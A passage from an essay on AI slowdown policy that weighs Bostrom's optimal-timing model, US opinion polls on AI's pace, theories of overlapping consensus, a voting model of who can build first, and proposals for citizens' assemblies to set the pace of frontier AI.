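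Perhaps the best factual case against a slowdown is a 2025 essay by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which argues that AI is a "normal technology". They expect it to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adopt new tools slowly. If so, people can deal with problems as they appear, and a slowdown would mostly delay the benefits. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is evidence against gradual progress inside the laboratories, but it doesn't show how fast hospitals or factories will change.

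Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the two sides can simply compromise. Restricting powerful AI to a few developers might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power, which worries Narayanan and Kapoor more. Open models spread power more widely but would make a superintelligence harder to contain.

### Lives lost by waiting

People who agree about the danger may still disagree about whether to wait, because people would also die during the delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure.

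Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, this would rise to about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Compared with never building it, a launch raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, x would have to be below 33%.

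The more realistic choice is when to launch. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die before they can benefit. Suppose that a person has a constant chance m of dying each year, and that research lowers the risk from AI at a rate r. In a simplified version of Bostrom's timing model, which ignores the comparatively small value of the years before the launch, someone who only wants to live as long as possible should wait until the risk has fallen to:

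m / (m + r)

If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level every year, the best waiting times are roughly:

| Years the person can expect to live without superintelligence | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 3 months | 6 years |
| 40 | none | 9 years | 15 years |
| 60 | none | 12 years | 18 years |

Two people with 40 years left can therefore want dates 15 years apart just because they disagree about the risk. Two people who both put the risk at 50% can want dates 12 years apart just because one is much older. The value of waiting also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk fell by only 1% of its level each year, a person with 40 years left who put it at 50% would gain nothing by waiting.

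Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have the most reason to want superintelligence soon, and that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date for it earlier. Someone who thinks that 70 good years make a complete life would wait much longer. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because old people often value further years highly.

The model makes short delays look more harmful than they are because it assumes a life expectancy of 40 years with a constant death rate. That implies that 2.5% of people die each year, but the real figure is about 0.75%. At that rate, the nine-year wait in the table becomes 19 years. The right wait for people alive today is probably between 9 and 19 years, because their death rate would rise as they aged.

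A bigger limitation is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. If future generations count equally, safety becomes far more important than speed. If civilisation could last a million years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add 10,000 years of civilisation on average, while a year's delay would lose one year. In an online discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to critics that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, all things considered, but thinks the view deserves some weight in a "moral parliament". In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

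The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient risks only their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. But a ten-year delay imposed by a government would also be fatal to some people who never agreed to it. A 30-year-old who hopes to have grandchildren and an 80-year-old with cancer could agree on every fact and still disagree about how long to wait.

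### Who gains from a delay?

A slower pace would also redistribute money and power. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who can imagine self-driving trucks taking over his route. A ten-year delay might let him keep his job until he retires, while an investor in self-driving trucks would go ten years without the expected profits.

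Companies have similar conflicts of interest. Karpf objects that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, since the government would make Anthropic's competitors adopt tests and audits that it already uses. A rule can be good for both safety and the company that proposes it, but competitors have reason to suspect that company's motives.

Opponents of a slowdown also fear the powers that governments would need to enforce one. Bostrom warns that a pause could require a strong control apparatus and push society toward totalitarianism. If the pause exempted national security, AI development might move into the military, where the public would see less of it. A pause that governments had called brief could also become permanent. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, concede that it would create some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the present race creates more.

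Both sides fear concentrated power. One side expects it to come from inspectors and emergency laws, and the other from whoever builds superintelligence first. They could therefore agree on some safeguards, such as courts that can overrule the inspectors and a ban on using the exempted military systems against citizens. A government could also settle part of the dispute over money by compensating people such as truck drivers and investors, but it couldn't compensate a rival that wants superintelligence in order to dominate everyone else.

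### What people mean by "too fast"

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September, and 64% thought so, while only 8% thought it was moving too slowly. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares this with four other national polls from the same year:

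| Pollster and dates | Sample | What the pollster asked | Answers | Democrats and Republicans who say "too fast", "slow down" or "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI in the US is moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly | 64% and 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up | 68% and 41% |
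| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI, keep the current pace, or go faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% go faster | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough | 76% and 54% |
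| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly | 82% and 59% |

Support for slowing or stopping depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac and CBS asked about it within about a week of each other, but Quinnipiac found 77% support and CBS found 55%. Quinnipiac's option was to slow or stop only "until their safety can be evaluated", which sounds reasonable and might not take long. The CBS question set no such limit, and more than a third of respondents preferred the current pace.

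The most consistent result across the five polls is that few people (1–8%) want AI to go faster. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly and 16% were unsure. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies.

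These polls cover only Americans, so they can't show what the rest of the world wants. Americans who answer "too fast" also don't necessarily support a particular treaty. They may be worried about jobs, cheating at school, cyberattacks or extinction, and none of the five questions mentioned Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Suppose 70% of the people who say "too fast" would accept legal limits on American companies, and 70% of those would also accept an agreement that let China catch up. Support would fall from 64% to 31%. The 70% figures are invented, but each condition in a real treaty will lose some supporters.

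People also disagree about who should be in charge of AI. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, about 80% of voters preferred careful development to rapid progress meant to stay ahead of countries like China. But 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

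A better question would separate people who want a short delay from those who never want AGI built. A 2025 survey described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* asked when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from "never" through "eventually, but not soon" to as fast as possible. Pollsters could also ask who would enforce the delay and whether China would have to comply.

Still, these polls weaken one argument against a slowdown. Trump says the United States must keep racing because of China. But fewer than half of Americans think competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy, while about eight in ten think keeping AI under human control should be (Ortutay and Sanders). An American president who negotiated a slowdown would have to persuade the public of the details, but probably not that AI needs restraint.

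### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why

People can agree on a slower pace for AI without agreeing on the reasons for it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how a society could be stable when its citizens had deeply different religions and philosophies. His answer was an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same basic political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs.

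Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce that lasts only while neither side is strong enough to win. His example of such a truce was religious toleration in the sixteenth century, when Catholics and Protestants each thought that a ruler should enforce the true faith. Either side would have ended toleration if it had become dominant. In an overlapping consensus, people keep supporting the arrangement even when their own side grows stronger.

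Rawls was writing about citizens of a democracy, not rival powers, but his test of whether an agreement would survive a change in the balance of power is also useful for a slowdown. If China restrains itself only because it expects to lose a race, it will stop holding back once it expects to win. But if its leaders fear that superintelligence would escape their control, they have a reason to hold back even when they are ahead. Any reason that would survive such a change is enough, so they don't have to share MIRI's view of the danger or American views about freedom.

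The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), where people agree on a particular decision but not on the theory behind it, as they often do. Some want to protect an endangered species for its own sake, others want to keep an ecosystem stable, and others think the species might yield a medicine. They can pass the same law without settling which reason is best.

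For example, all 1,386 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement by AI company employees, made the same request, but the comments published with the statement give different reasons. One commenter emphasises that society may not be ready for AI that exceeds the best people. Another writes about AI agents that can exploit real software, and a third looks forward to curing diseases once people can manage the risks.

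Sunstein also discussed the reverse case, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. "Humans must stay in control of AI" is one such principle. Trump, Xi and the head of a safety group can all endorse it because it doesn't specify how many chips to switch off. For a slowdown, agreeing on specific limits without a shared philosophy would be much more useful than agreeing only on a slogan.

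Some specific terms could appeal to people on opposite sides:

| Term | Why worried people might accept it | Why people who favour speed might accept it | What they would still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the tools for verification now, with no promise to use them | A later slowdown becomes possible | Nothing slows down yet | Who controls the tools |
| Exempt specialised medical AI from limits | It is an unlikely route to superintelligence | Work on cures continues | What counts as specialised |
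| Start the limits only when agreed warning signs appear | They expect the signs soon | They expect the signs late or never | Whether the signs would come in time |
| Pause for about a year at roughly human-level AI | Researchers can study the systems that matter most | The delay is short | When to resume |
| Halt until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe | It avoids a gamble with everyone's life | Few would accept it | Whether the halt would ever end |

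Warning signs are especially helpful in disputes about facts, because each side expects events to prove it right. In an online discussion of Plan A, one sceptic of rapid takeoffs promised to support some international limits if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year, caused more than 20% unemployment, or created a security threat far greater than any so far. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion should expect at least one of these to happen, but it might happen too late. A company could automate AI research long before a fifth of workers lost their jobs, so a measure of progress inside the laboratories would be a safer trigger.

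The one-year pause appeals to people who otherwise seem to disagree about AI. In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to reach human-level AI quickly and then wait before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance very fast in the first weeks or months after researchers can study the finished system, and still quite fast for about another year. Plan A also stops at about the level of human experts, and Amodei wants an extra year or two shortly before AI reaches critical levels. All three proposals could use the same inspectors and off switches.

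Their reasons would matter again when the year ended. In Bostrom's models, the best time to launch is often within months or a few years, while Soares would probably want to keep waiting for decades. An agreement can start a pause without giving reasons, but people need some shared standard for ending it. They will also have to interpret the agreement when researchers invent something it doesn't cover. A new method that makes AI cheaper would violate the spirit of an agreement meant to save jobs, but it may be harmless if the purpose was to prevent loss of control.

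Supporters could also make a slowdown more attractive by describing it differently. A Semafor column on Plan A calls the plan's sudden statesmanship "a bit like a fairy tale", but suggests that the promise of prosperity might persuade more people than fear. Someone who mainly wants prosperity could support a slowdown on those terms if they believed that most of the benefits of today's models were still to come.

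### Five actors and five dates

Suppose that five actors want superintelligence in 2, 5, 10 and 15 years, and never. Each prefers dates closer to its own favourite. If they vote between pairs of dates, 10 years wins every time. Three actors prefer it to 5 years, three prefer it to 15, and four prefer it to never, as long as the actor who wants 15 years would rather have superintelligence in 10 years than not at all.

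But if any of them can build it alone, it arrives in two years. The date depends on how many of the five must consent before anyone may go ahead:

| Consent required | When superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|
| One actor | 2 years |
| Two actors | 5 years |
| Three actors | 10 years |
| Four actors | 15 years |
| All five | Never |

The actors disagree equally deeply in every row, so their disagreement alone doesn't determine the pace, which also depends on who can act without the others. This would be true even if all five had the same goals and differed only in their estimates of the risk, as in the unilateralist's curse.

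To secure a ten-year delay, the three more patient actors have to keep the other two from building, but they don't have to change their minds. That is easy if the two impatient actors have no chips, and close to impossible if one of them is a superpower. A patient actor could also break the arrangement, since the one that wants to wait forever might bomb the data centres in year ten if it has missiles.

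Besides persuading or forcing an impatient actor to wait, the others can make waiting less harmful to it. Suppose the most impatient actor counts each year of delay as a loss of one point, so that an eight-year wait until year ten means a loss of eight. It will comply if it expects to lose more than eight points by breaking away, through sanctions or an accident with its own AI. If it is in a hurry because its citizens are dying of cancer, the others could exempt cancer research from the limits and perhaps halve its loss from waiting. The expected loss from breaking away would then have to be only a little more than four points. So although the actors don't need to have the same reasons, it helps a great deal if they know each other's reasons.

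### Who should decide?

In the example, a majority vote gives ten years only because everyone accepts that these five actors should vote, with one vote each. Real governments and companies have not agreed on who should vote or how many votes each should have. This matters for stability because people are more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they think the right people made it fairly.

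The heads of AI companies know the technology and can slow their own work immediately, but nobody elected them. Karpf's objection is partly practical. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. If outside evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees they work beside earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from the industry's own backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, a client whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop. He thinks bank supervisors do better because governments require banks to admit them and can impose large fines.

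Governments have more authority and could pay evaluators from taxes, but they have problems too. Kornbluh argues that democracies need a faster way to control AI, and complains that the American government's AI testing centre has changed its name twice but is still in the Commerce Department. A deal between the United States and China would also set the pace for everyone, although only about a fifth of the world's people live in those countries. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the two would at first be the only members of the executive council, which would make decisions quicker but give the rest of the world little say.

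Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants ordinary people to decide how fast AI advances. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), published in September, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, describe the race as two stag hunts, one inside the other. Companies won't slow down because their rivals might not, and governments won't force them to because the other country might not do the same. Landemore and Tang argue that to trust each other, the players need both verification and a witness every side believes, and that evaluators chosen by the companies can't reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the companies and national governments.

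Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen people who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. Ireland and France have used them for difficult questions. Their members don't have shares to protect or elections to win. But a global assembly of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to population would have only about 40 American and 170 Chinese members. The US government would be unlikely to let it set the pace of AI, and the Chinese government might not let its Chinese members speak freely. The assembly also couldn't count chips or punish cheating itself, so its recommendations would matter only if governments or companies had agreed to follow them.

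An assembly also takes time to organise. A month earlier, Landemore had suggested a faster start in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then improve the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies and referendums would feed into a final global assembly.

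A chatbot consultation could build on a 2023 project in which Anthropic and a partner organisation collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, that model was less biased than the standard one. Landemore concedes that a chatbot consultation would have limited legitimacy, since it would miss people who don't use chatbots. The chatbots could also distort the answers. She cites an Economist investigation of 25 leading models, which found that some were more secular or individualist than any society in a survey of 88 countries.

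Landemore's constitution would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that ignore it face some consequences. People also agreed on that declaration without sharing reasons for it. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people from opposed ideologies had accepted its list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why. But governments violate the declaration every day, as Landemore admits, and a slowdown that a single defector could end needs far better compliance.

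An assembly would probably be most useful for questions experts can't answer, such as how much risk people should accept in return for cures. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies should set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether the officials acted properly. A government could then respond to a violation in hours without waiting for 1,000 people to meet. Critiques such as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argue that researchers pay too much attention to these temporary groups and should study the lasting publics that shape how people behave. A ten-year slowdown would need parties, unions and voters to keep defending it long after the assembly ended.

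In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is meant to apply even if the first has been met, which would give the public something close to a veto.

The strongest argument for the condition is that everyone would bear the risk, while the strongest against it is that delay also kills people, and nobody has asked for their consent either. The two sides therefore disagree about what should happen while the public is undecided. The polls give the signatories some support, since hardly anyone wants to speed up AI development. But only 12% in the CBS poll wanted companies to stop developing AI, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes Americans as wanting to slow AI down without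 stopping it. A ban on superintelligence alone might be more popular, because people could keep the AI they already use.

"Strong" buy-in could mean 51% in an American poll or two thirds of the voters in every large country, and these thresholds would be met at very different dates. Governments would do better to choose the threshold early, because once a company has finished a system and says it can cure cancer, both sides will know which definition favors them.
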